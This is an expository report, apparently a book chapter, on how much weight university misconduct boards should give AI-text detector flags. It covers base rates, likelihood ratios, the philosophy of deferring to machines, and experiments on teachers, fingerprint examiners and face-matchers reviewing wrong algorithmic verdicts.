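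### Confusing the false positive rate with the chance of innocence

In the worked example, a flagged student has a 9% chance of being innocent, or 35% if the base rate is 2%. A lecturer who reads that the detector has a 1% false positive rate may wrongly conclude that the chance is only 1%. This confuses the probability of a flag given innocence with the probability of innocence given a flag. Lawyers call this mistake the *prosecutor's fallacy* and statisticians the *transposed conditional*. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, recommends that expert reports include a standard paragraph warning readers against it.

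An early OpenAI detector caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, according to Real World Data Science's *OpenAI’s text classifier won’t calm fears about AI-written homework* (2023). A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3. If 10% of essays were AI-written, roughly three out of four flagged essays would have been human-written, but someone who made the mistake above would have been 91% sure of guilt. OpenAI later withdrew the tool because of its low accuracy.

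### Screening everyone and testing a suspect

The base rate is the right prior if the university scans every essay and the board knows nothing else about the student. Other evidence can change that prior. Suppose a student can't explain the main argument of his essay, and that AI wrote the essay in half of such cases. The prior odds are then even, and a flag from the same detector raises them to 90 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

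This calculation works only if the suspicion rests on something other than what the detector measures. Suppose a lecturer picks out essays because the prose is smooth and predictable, and AI wrote 20% of those she picks. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a flag would raise the probability that AI wrote an essay to 96%. But the honest students she picked also write predictable prose, which tends to set off many detectors. If the false positive rate among them is 10%, the likelihood ratio is only 9 and the probability is 69%. The first calculation is too high because it counts predictable prose twice, once as the reason for the lecturer's suspicion and again as independent evidence from the detector.

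The same thing happens if the flag comes first. Bassett and colleagues describe staff who search a flagged essay for em dashes or words like "delve" and present what they find as confirmation. If the detector's score already reflects these features, finding them again adds little. *Who Wrote This?* recommends collecting new evidence instead, for example by asking the student to defend the argument against an unexpected objection. A poor answer could come from nerves, but it wouldn't depend on the detector's score.

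### Combining several detectors

Suppose Jana's university runs her essay through three detectors, each with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, and only one flags it. Conflicting results like these featured in *Newby v. Adelphi*, a student's lawsuit against his university. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of its own. The detector fails to flag 10% of AI essays and 99% of human ones, so the ratio is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.101. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the three results combine to:

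90 × 0.101 × 0.101 ≈ 0.92

The results nearly cancel, so a prior probability of 10% falls only to about 9%. Two positive results would have a combined likelihood ratio of 8,100, raising the same prior to 99.9%.

Both results depend heavily on the detectors being independent. If a second detector always gives the same answer as the first, its agreement adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 90. If the second detector flags nearly every AI essay that the first caught, but also half of the human essays that the first wrongly flagged, its agreement only roughly doubles the odds. The same caution applies to majority votes among AI judges built from similar models.

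Evidence on how often detectors share errors is mixed. According to *Who Wrote This?*, all seven detectors in the 2023 study of TOEFL essays wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 essays, probably because the same predictable wording triggered them all. If the detectors had made errors independently at their average rate, all seven would have flagged at most three. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that two detectors built in different ways shared about as many false flags as independence would predict (5,278 against 5,422).

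Misses were correlated in that study, most strongly between detectors from the same developer. When detectors tend to miss the same AI-written texts, two negatives are weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. If one of the two negatives in Jana's case adds no information to the other, the combined ratio is about 9 instead of 0.92, which raises a 10% prior to 50%.

Agreement between detectors is real evidence when their errors have been measured and are largely independent, so Bassett and colleagues go too far in comparing the use of several detectors to asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that when a flag from any one of three fake-image detectors was enough, 20.7% of genuine images were false positives. Requiring two to agree cut this to 1.7%. But requiring agreement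 can also miss most fakes. On a smaller set of images, the two detectors that differed most never both flagged a genuine image, but they both flagged only 15 of 200 fakes.

The board also has to see the result from every detector the lecturer used. If a lecturer tries five independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, an honest essay has about a 5% chance of being flagged at least once. Reporting only the flag would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

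### The risk over a whole degree

A student who submits 40 honest essays has 40 chances of a false flag. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, the probability of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (Ardito, 2023) makes the same calculation for 70 essays and gets 50.5%. A false positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the risk over 40 essays to about 4%.

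These figures assume that every honest student runs the same risk with every essay. If errors follow writing style, the risk is uneven. The detector described earlier wrongly flags 10% of essays by one-twentieth of honest students and about 0.5% of essays by the rest. Over 40 essays, a student in the small group has a 98.5% chance of at least one false flag and can expect four. Any other honest student has about a 19% chance of at least one. Overall, about 23% of honest students are flagged at least once, compared with 33% if all ran the same risk, but some are flagged repeatedly.

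A student whose style triggers the detector will keep triggering it, so boards could easily mistake four flags against one student for a habit of cheating. Four flags would be overwhelming evidence if the detector's errors were independent, but errors caused by a student's style are not. Before treating earlier flags as corroboration, a board should check how the detector scores work that the same student wrote under supervision.

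### The unknown base rate and the standard of proof

Bassett and colleagues object that nobody knows what share of essays in a real course are AI-written, so nobody can calculate the probability that a flag is right. They conclude that detector scores cannot meet the balance of probabilities, the "more likely than not" standard.

They illustrate the objection with the same 90% and 1% rates used here, and find that a flagged text has a 47.6%, 90.9% or 97.5% chance of being AI-written for base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% respectively. Only the lowest figure is under 50%. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a flag makes AI authorship more likely than not whenever the base rate is above about 1.1%. A board can know whether the base rate is above that threshold without knowing the exact rate. In the admissions programme that Isley and colleagues studied, where GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants in the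 2025 cycle, a base rate below 1% is hardly plausible.

Courts don't define "beyond reasonable doubt" as a percentage, but if 95% stands in for it, the same flag meets that standard only when the base rate is above 17%. If the detector's false positive rate were 0.1%, the base rate would have to be above about 2%. For writers whose own work is wrongly flagged 10% of the time, the base rate would have to be above 10% to meet the balance of probabilities and above 68% to reach 95%.

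A university can also estimate its base rate from the share of essays flagged:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the worked example, the detector flags 9.9% of essays, and (9.9 − 1)/(90 − 1) recovers the 10%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used a more elaborate version of this correction that includes uncertainty about the detectors' errors. It estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimates ranged from under 6% on American government sites to almost 30% on .com sites, so a figure from one population is not a reliable estimate for another. The interval for a single course would also be much wider than the one for five million web pages.

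The estimate also depends on the detector's error rates, and here Bassett and colleagues have a stronger point. Students who now read AI text every day may have started to write more like it, and less like the older essays used to measure false positives. If the true false positive rate were 10% instead of 1%, the probability in the worked example would drop from 91% to 50%. An error in the true positive rate matters much less. If the detector caught 80% of AI essays instead of 90%, the likelihood ratio would only fall from 90 to 80. Uncertainty about how often detectors flag today's honest writers is therefore a bigger problem than the unknown base rate, and universities could reduce it by testing detectors on new essays written under supervision.

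A board that meets the standard on average will still wrongly punish some people. If it upheld all 990 flags in the worked example, it would be right 91% of the time and would find 90 honest students guilty.

### Reporting a flag as a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists have the same difficulty with DNA and shoe prints, and they usually report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the court. *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) explains to lawyers the approach of Europe's network of forensic institutes. An expert must compare at least two accounts of events, normally the prosecution's and the defence's. Saying that glass on a suspect's clothes is "consistent with" a broken window is misleading, because it ignores how probable the glass would be if he had nothing to do with the break-in. In the guideline's burglary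 example, the expert reports that the DNA on a hammer is about 400 times more likely if the suspect handled it than if someone else did and the suspect's DNA got there indirectly.

A detector report in this form might read: "This result is about 90 times more probable if a language model wrote the essay than if a student on this course wrote it." That statement would address only what the Forensic Science Regulator calls the *source* level, which concerns where a trace came from. What the student did is a question at the *activity* level. Whether the student's actions broke the rules corresponds to the *offence* level, which the guidance leaves to the court.

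The Regulator allows an expert to give a ratio to two significant figures if the data are relevant, sound and plentiful. If the data are more limited, the expert should give only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". An expert who relies on experience alone should say so and give no number. Most universities that use detectors could probably justify an order of magnitude at best. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, concluded that detectors were not yet suitable for high-stakes forensic work.

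To put a number on what a flag proves, a university would need two collections of texts of known origin, one written by students and the other by current AI models given the same assignments. Garland recommends dividing the student essays by first language, degree programme, year and type of task, and reporting a false positive rate for each group. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, a test with no false flags on 300 human essays supports a likelihood ratio of only 90 for a detector that catches 90% of AI essays. A ratio of 900 would require about 3,000 human essays per group.

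The test essays should also match the disputed one in length. Janga and Zhan (*How Short Is Too Short?*, 2026) set a threshold for the free detector Binoculars meant to give a 5% false positive rate on passages of 200 tokens. On passages of 10 tokens, it wrongly flagged 29%, because a score averaged over fewer tokens varies more by chance. Even with a separate threshold for each length, the likelihood ratio of a flag was only about 12 at 200 tokens and 2 at 10 tokens. They propose that a detector return "insufficient evidence at this length" when it would catch too few AI texts to be useful. Error rates also varied by genre. With another simple detector, the same threshold at 50 tokens wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of news passages.

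Finally, the validation has to cover the board's actual result. When Isley and colleagues counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results as flags, the false positive rate on older essays rose about tenfold. Jana's board has a score of 62%, so it needs to know how often AI essays and honest essays score around 62%, not how often they score above 20%. If 3% of AI essays and 0.1% of honest ones fall in that range, the likelihood ratio is 30. The ratio for that range could be lower than the ratio for all flags, because an essay written entirely by AI would normally score close to 100%.

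## When it is reasonable to defer to a machine

Suppose the university does this testing, and Jana's board learns that a score of around 62% is 30 times more probable for an AI-written essay than for an honest one. The board members have also read the essay, and it sounds to them like a student's work. They now have to decide how much weight, if any, to give that impression. Philosophers have long debated the same problem for patients and doctors, and have recently extended the debate to AI.

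### Replacing one's own judgment

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive *pre-empts* a person's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than being weighed alongside them. Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies it to belief. On her account, a patient should treat a doctor as an authority if the patient conscientiously judges that adopting the doctor's belief is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone. The doctor's belief then replaces the patient's own reasons on that question.

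The replaced reasons still exist. A driver who stops at a red light may still be in a hurry and worry about a fine, but neither reason counts, because the law has settled what to do.

The main argument for pre-emption is that it improves accuracy. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of essays and a lecturer about 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 320 essays in every 1,000, and the detector will be right about 285 of those. If the lecturer gives the detector extra weight but still overrules it in 64 of the disagreements, and picks them no better than chance, she corrects 7 errors and introduces 57. Her accuracy is then 90%, compared with 70% on her own and 95% if she had always followed the detector. Raz concluded that only complete deference brings a person up to the authority's level.

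Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a green or a red light will flash. If green comes up 75% of the time, people tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right on about 62.5% of trials. Rats choose green every time and are right on 75%.

### Weighing the verdict with other evidence

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) rejects pre-emption and treats experts as advisers. On this *total-evidence* view, an expert's word is evidence, often very strong, that a person should weigh with everything else. She points out that courts already treat expert witnesses this way, since jurors would have little left to do if an expert's opinion replaced their own.

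Lackey's best-known objection concerns absurd verdicts. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and answers that the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey argues that this answer brings weighing back in, because the patient can only recognise the advice as absurd by comparing it with what he already knows about pills, and pre-emption was supposed to stop him from using that knowledge.

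Lackey also denies that the accuracy argument supports complete deference, because a person would be more accurate if they followed the authority except when its verdict is highly doubtful. The lecturer in the example gains accuracy if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the detector. If she overruled it 20 times and was right 15 times, her accuracy would rise from 95% to 96%. Raz's argument applies only when she has no other relevant information, so it doesn't cover a case in which a student brings dated drafts.

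Pre-emption is also hard to apply when authorities disagree. If one detector flags an essay and another clears it, a board cannot let each result replace all its other reasons. It could prefer the detector with the better test results, but that would be weighing evidence. Lackey adds that people who let an authority settle a question stop collecting their own evidence, and so have little to rely on if they later stop trusting the authority. A university that drops its detector after three years might have no drafts or interview notes with which to reopen old cases.

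Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a narrow form of pre-emption, in which an expert's verdict replaces only reasons that fall within the expert's field and that the expert has presumably already considered. A layperson who adds those reasons to the verdict counts them twice, or weighs them less competently than the expert did. Grundmann compares these reasons to the red appearance of objects under a red lamp. Once an observer knows about the lamp, the appearance is not evidence of the objects' real colour, however vivid it is.

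A person who defers to a machine can still use reasons that don't depend on her own judgment of the question. If a calculator displays "2+2=5", its owner can reject the result because textbooks and mathematicians agree on a different answer, without relying on her own arithmetic. Grundmann accepts the awkward consequence that a patient in an isolated community, with no way to learn what other doctors prescribe, might be rational to believe a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills. But he also warns against rejecting verdicts because they sound wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a player picks one of three doors, and the game-show host opens a losing door and offers a switch to the other closed one. About 85% of people refuse, although switching doubles their chance of winning.

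Grundmann's version suits authorship disputes well because it is clear which evidence a detector has and hasn't processed. It has processed the wording of Jana's essay. If it is better than the board at judging wording, the board should give no weight to its own feeling that the prose sounds human. But the detector never processed her drafts, her notes or her answers at the hearing, so even a defender of pre-emption has to weigh them. The two views therefore disagree about whether the board's impression of the prose should count, but both require the board to weigh the drafts. A board that finds the drafts convincing and follows the score anyway can't justify its decision on either view.

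### Extending the argument to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that pre-emption is riskier with AI than with human experts. People who hear that a system is highly accurate may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. AI systems also lack many of the signs that help people notice when an expert is failing, such as hesitation or an incoherent explanation. The second concern applies less to detectors that report a confidence level, such as GPTZero, provided the university has checked that low-confidence results are wrong more often.

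Lange proposes that a user should defer to an AI system with an established advantage over human judgment, unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

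He presents this as a total-evidence view, but deferring by default with listed exceptions is close to Grundmann's narrowed pre-emption. The last exception would apply in almost any authorship dispute where the student produces evidence of how she worked. The first would apply if the board used the detector's score to show that she broke the rules, since whether she did depends on what the rules allow.

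*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise and that high accuracy alone therefore does not oblige anyone to rely on them. A board that accepts this would still have to decide how strong an AI system's output is as evidence, because a tool such as a thermometer can provide evidence without having expertise.

### Testimony or instrument reading

A classmate who tells the board that Jana bought her essay vouches for the claim, can explain how she knows, and will be to blame if she made it up. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) describes the usual view among philosophers that only people can give *testimony*, because a testifier must intend to inform, bear responsibility for the truth of what she says, and be someone others can trust. Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher he cites, calls automated train announcements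 fake testimony.

An AI system cannot vouch for its verdict or take the blame for it. Unlike a detector, a chatbot can respond to questions about its verdict, but its replies are also generated text and do not necessarily show how it reached that verdict.

An institution can instead treat the output as an instrument reading. A driver can know the fuel level from a gauge because the fuel in the tank moves the needle, and comes to trust the gauge because it keeps being right. If it reads too high, the driver finds out when the car runs out of fuel. Misconduct boards seldom find out whether a detector was right, so their trust in it has to rest on tests that other people have run.

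Freiman thinks neither category fits chatbots, since accounts of instruments deal with signals, not statements in ordinary language. He proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", but naming it doesn't establish when such beliefs are justified. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, similarly complains that new AI-specific concepts do little to answer the important questions. It suggests treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, but only as a model.

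How a court classifies a machine's output has practical effects. In 2015, an American appeals court heard the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, who said that border officers had arrested him in Mexico. An officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled tack north of the border. The court accepted that a tack placed by hand would have been a person's out-of-court assertion, but it treated the automatic one as the product of a mechanical process, more like physical evidence.

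Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), argues that a machine's output differs in an important way from physical evidence. Jurors can examine a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but they can't tell from looking at a machine's output whether it is true. As with a witness's testimony, its value depends on whether the source deserves belief. A machine's design may make it produce falsehoods, its output may be ambiguous, or it may analyse the facts wrongly. Roth asks only whether treating machines as sources with credibility would help courts reach accurate decisions, so she doesn't need to show that machines think.

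The programmer cannot serve as the witness either. Roth cites a blood-test case in which the laboratory technicians could not say independently whether the blood contained drugs, because they could only refer to the machine's data. Similarly, a detector's engineers could explain how the software works, but they do not know who wrote Jana's essay.

Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague said so, without having seen the test results. The oncologist may even know that the diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer the patient's questions, so Lackey argues that she isn't in a position to assert it as an expert. A lecturer who writes "AI-generated" on a referral form because of a detector's score has the same problem, and has no colleague to ask for the reasons. It would be more accurate to report the score as the detector's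 output, along with the detector's version and tested error rates.

### Why a high probability may not be enough

Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that even a correctly calculated probability can justify blaming someone. In their standard case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but the organisers sold only 100 tickets, so 900 people got in without paying. The organisers sue John, knowing only that he was in the crowd. There is a 90% chance that he did not pay, which is far above the civil standard of proof. Yet most people think it would be wrong to find against him.

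Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, begin with a bus that causes harm. Courts will accept an eyewitness's word that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, even if such witnesses are right only about 70% of the time. They are much more reluctant if the only evidence is that the company runs 70% of the local buses. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* (2015), note that courts often exclude statistical evidence even when it makes the claim just as probable as individual evidence would. But in 1980 a Michigan court found the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

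Enoch and his co-authors explain the difference in terms of *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it were false. If John had bought a ticket, the attendance figures would have been almost the same, and the organisers would still have had their case against him. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably have said so. Sensitivity also matters for incentives, because John would gain nothing by buying a ticket if courts decided such cases on attendance figures.

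A rival explanation uses *safety*, where a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. The organisers could easily have sued one of the 100 people who paid, while a witness with a clear view of John climbing the fence could not easily have been wrong. Both tests depend on which alternative situations count as close to the real one, and philosophers have not agreed on how to decide that.

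The base rate in Jana's course is evidence of the gatecrasher kind. "Most students on this course used AI, so Jana probably did" would apply equally to every student, whatever they had done. A detector score is different because it depends on her own text. If a cheating student had written his essay himself, he would have submitted different words, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate would probably not have flagged them. Like a footprint or a DNA trace, a flag comes from the individual case, even though investigators need statistics about other people to interpret it.

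The resemblance fails for some writers. Suppose a detector flags nine out of ten essays that a student writes himself. If he then submits an AI-written essay and is accused, the flag is not sensitive, because the detector would probably have flagged the essay even if he had written it. Safety can also fail. In Las Vergnas's trials, Pangram's label on a sentence sometimes changed when the surrounding text did, so a finding that rests on one highlighted sentence could easily have been different.

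However, sensitivity does not measure the strength of evidence. Flags from OpenAI's withdrawn detector usually passed the sensitivity test, since the software probably would not have flagged the essay if the student had written it honestly. But the flags were weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.9. In a class where half the essays are AI-written, such a flag raises the probability from 50% to only 74%, and most of that figure comes from the rate of AI use in the class. With the stronger detector in the earlier example, a flag raises the probability from 10% to 91%, so nearly all of it comes from the student's own essay. A board that quotes a final probability should therefore also state the probability before the flag, because otherwise it may be punishing a student largely for what classmates did.

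### Whether the accused can refute a flag

Ardito objects that detectors are not falsifiable. A detector gives no evidence for its result, so the student has no reasoning to challenge. He adds that finding a prompt that reproduces the essay would not prove that a model wrote it, because a user can make a language model output any text.

Ardito is right that an accused student can't check the software's reasoning, but she may still be able to refute the accusation. "AI wrote this essay" is a claim about past events, and those events leave other evidence. A driver accused by a speed camera can show that his car was in a repair shop that day, even though he can't check the camera's inner workings. Ardito's examples include a student who proved her innocence in 2023 with drafts that Google Docs had saved automatically. Another student got the case dropped after paying for legal advice and consulting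 a linguist.

These examples also show that some students can defend themselves more easily than others. A student who writes in a notebook, or in a program that keeps no history, may have no evidence to offer, and few students can afford a linguist. If many honest students keep no drafts, a lack of drafts is only weak evidence of guilt. Drafts are also weaker evidence of innocence now that AI agents can fake them.

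A university could require students to write in software that records every change. Ardito considers this invasive and is troubled that students might welcome it because it could protect them from false accusations. He prefers oral examinations and scheduled meetings with a tutor while the work is in progress. A tutor who discussed Jana's argument with her in March can tell the board something about how the essay developed and answer its questions. The meeting takes place before anyone suspects her, unlike an interview held after her essay is flagged.

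Ardito's objection does hold against a board that would uphold the score whatever drafts or answers the student produced, since nothing could then refute the accusation. But the fault would lie with the board's procedure, not the software. Before the hearing, board members could write down what evidence would lead them to drop the case. If they can't think of any, the hearing gives the student no real chance to defend herself.

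### Conditions for deference

Both views require a track record in similar cases, but for different purposes. On the pre-emption view, the record must show that the system outperforms the decision-maker on this kind of question, because the decision-maker's own judgment will no longer correct the system's mistakes. On the total-evidence view, the record determines how much weight the output gets, so even a mediocre system's output can count as some evidence.

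Roth warns that developers often validate systems under ideal conditions, while users rely on them most in difficult cases. For AI-text detectors, these include translated essays and texts that a person and a model wrote together. She also points out that a program whose yes-or-no answers are rarely wrong may still attach badly wrong numbers to them. For example, DNA software that rarely links the wrong person to a sample could overstate the strength of a match by orders of magnitude.

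The second condition is *independence*. Under pre-emption, a board may use only evidence that the machine has not taken into account. If the board instead weighs all the evidence, it must know which items overlap, or it will count some twice. In Grundmann's example, if 1,000 people who are each right slightly more than half the time do a sum separately and all get the same answer, their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. Agreement among three board members provides much less support if they all saw the detector's score before reading the essay, because the score may have influenced all of them.

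The third is *a way to detect failure*. Lange requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks of reliability, and a way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. He thinks few current AI systems meet these requirements, though some medical imaging systems come close because they have a narrow task, rigorous clinical validation, and doctors who can question odd results. A university could repeat its tests on supervised essays each term and record every case in which other evidence later overturned a flag.

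A good commercial detector may already have an adequate track record on essays written entirely by a student or entirely by a model. The other two conditions depend mostly on the university. If every reader sees the score first and nobody tests the detector on new student work, the university meets neither, however accurate the detector is.

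## Experiments with experts who review wrong AI verdicts

Universities and police forces that use AI verdicts usually rely on a person to catch the mistakes. Experimenters can test this by planting wrong outputs and measuring how much of each error reviewers leave uncorrected. One large recent test concerned school marks rather than authorship, but the teachers were in much the same position as Jana's lecturer, reviewing a student's work that already had an AI score.

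### The Greek teacher experiment

In a preregistered experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student answer in their own subject, marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out.

Each teacher saw work that had been given a mark of 5. The mark was too harsh for some teachers' version, which had four correct parts and deserved 8, and too lenient for the others' version, which had only one correct part and deserved 2. The researchers told a random subset of the teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and told the rest that it came from an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

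The main outcome was the distance between the teacher's mark and the correct one, so a teacher who kept the 5 was three points off. The table shows the average distance under each label.

| The mark of 5 was | Right mark | Colleague label | AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

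When the mark was too harsh, the error that remained after the teachers' review was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as coming from an AI. This regression estimate adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. Both differences are a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale.

Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still off by 1.4 points on average, even with the answer in front of them. They may have been reluctant to move far from any mark already on the page, or they may have disagreed with how the checklist scored answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every teacher saw a suggested mark.

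When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. This result alone is weak evidence that the label didn't matter, because the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both groups together, they found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

Under both labels, teachers left more error in place when the mark was too lenient than when it was too harsh. The AI label added different amounts of error in the two cases, but this does not mean that teachers catch an AI's lenient errors and miss its harsh ones.

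### Perceived ability, responsibility and fairness

After marking, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, fairness, intentions and sense of responsibility, and reported how well they understood its reasoning. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, and so let a strict AI mark stand.

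Other results in the paper cast doubt on this explanation. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks. It is therefore hard to see how greater perceived ability could have made them defer to the AI. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The paper calls this evidence suggestive.

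There is better evidence that distrust did not protect against deference. Teachers rated the AI grader as less fair than the colleague, and their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. They still let more of the AI's harsh error stand than the colleague's. Megalokonomou says "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). These are group averages, so they don't show whether the most distrustful teachers were the ones who deferred.

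For harsh marks, the AI label had its clearest effects among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those most confident with technology, adding between 0.44 and 0.53 points of error in these groups. The differences between groups are uncertain, so the study doesn't show that teachers who are confident with technology make worse reviewers, but it also gives universities no reason to expect them to be better.

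### What a labelling experiment can show

Teachers in each version saw the same work, checklist and wrong mark. Only the label varied, and it was assigned at random, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of believing that the mark came from an AI.

An experiment that measures how often reviewers let wrong marks stand doesn't show how many would remain in a real school, because that also depends on how often each grader is wrong. Suppose an AI grader gets 2 marks in every 100 badly wrong and reviewers let 60% of them stand, while human graders get 10 in every 100 badly wrong and reviewers let 50% stand. Then 1.2 wrong marks per 100 remain with the AI and 5 with the human graders, even though reviewers defer more to the AI. If the two error rates were swapped, 6 would remain with the AI and 1 with the human graders.

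The experiment also can't show whether the teachers could tell a wrong mark from a right one, since every mark they saw was wrong. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scores for teaching videos, avoids this problem by planting 26 wrong scores among 80 correct ones for 12 experts to review.

Experiments can also record what people think before they see the machine's answer, to measure how far they change their assessment as well as where they end up. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish doctors to assess invented patients before and after seeing a test result. They presented the result to some doctors as an AI prediction and to others as an ordinary dipstick test of the same accuracy.

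The Greek teachers completed the whole survey in about seven minutes, and no student's grade depended on it. A teacher marking real work may be tired or short of time, which could increase deference to the AI, but may also know the student and read the work more carefully.

### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Goulas and colleagues describe their study as the first experimental evidence on whether experts can oversee and correct an algorithm, but forensic researchers had studied a similar problem 15 years earlier. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software can search a database for similar prints and return a ranked list of candidates. An examiner then compares the crime-scene print with each candidate and reports a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

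Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave lists of candidate fingerprint matches to 23 qualified examiners, who thought they were doing routine casework. Each examiner received 160 prints of low or medium quality, with 10 or 20 candidates for each. About half the lists included the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

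In 55,200 comparisons, the examiners made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. Of these, 37 came from lists where the examiner had reported more than one match. At most one match per list could be correct, so these may have been clicking errors. The other 12 also clustered near the top, and they amount to about one false identification for every 300 lists. But the database held only about 3,000 people's prints, and a search of tens of millions would find more look-alikes.

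False identifications could cluster near the top of a list even if the ranking misled no one, because the software puts the most similar prints first and those are the easiest to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim answer that some false identifications happened when the true match was further down the same list, but a close look-alike could fool an examiner in that case too. Their second experiment gives better evidence because they shuffled some of the lists. Across all the lists in that experiment, false identifications still clustered near the top.

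Missed matches were much more common. Examiners failed to identify the true match in 27% of the comparisons where they should have, and the match's position on the list made no significant difference overall. They missed 26% of matches at the top and 26% at the bottom. But they spent longer on the top candidate, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list than one at the top.

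Changing the software's similarity scores had less effect than changing the ranking, so these results apply more directly to a detective with a ranked list of face-recognition candidates than to a lecturer with a detector score and no ranking.

### Matching faces after seeing an algorithm's answer

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) analyses how 343 volunteers, not trained examiners, judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Most saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed that the label came from either a computer or another human. A control group saw no labels. Of those who saw labels, half saw one label on a given pair and half saw the opposite, so the labels gave no evidence of the right answer.

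Without labels, participants wrongly matched 19% of the pairs that showed different people. This rose to 25% with a "same person" label and fell to 17% with a "different people" label. Participants recognised 66% of true matches with a "different people" label and 72% with a "same person" label.

Howard and colleagues used *signal detection theory* to find out why. It separates *sensitivity*, which is how well people can tell matches from non-matches, from the *criterion*, which is how much similarity they require before answering "same". If *z* converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, the formulas are:

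sensitivity = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

People could tell the faces apart about equally well with either label. Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same person" labels and 1.38 with "different people" labels, a difference small enough to be chance. But they required less similarity to judge two faces a match when the label was "same person", with a criterion of 0.05 compared with 0.27 for "different people". Similarly, a lecturer who sees a high detector score may notice the same things in an essay but need fewer of them to conclude that AI wrote it.

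The label's source made almost no difference here, whereas the AI label on harsh marks in Greece did have an effect. The choice of label changed false matches by 8.7 percentage points when volunteers thought a computer had supplied it, and by 8.3 points when they thought a person had. Yet 18% of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone, while 8% said the same of computers.

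One experiment suggests that a confidence score can affect how similar people think two faces are without affecting whom they identify as the culprit. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 online participants a suspect's photograph and three candidates, all presumably innocent, who were randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On average, participants rated the face scored 98 as most similar to the suspect, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But the 110 people who picked a culprit chose the three candidates about equally often.

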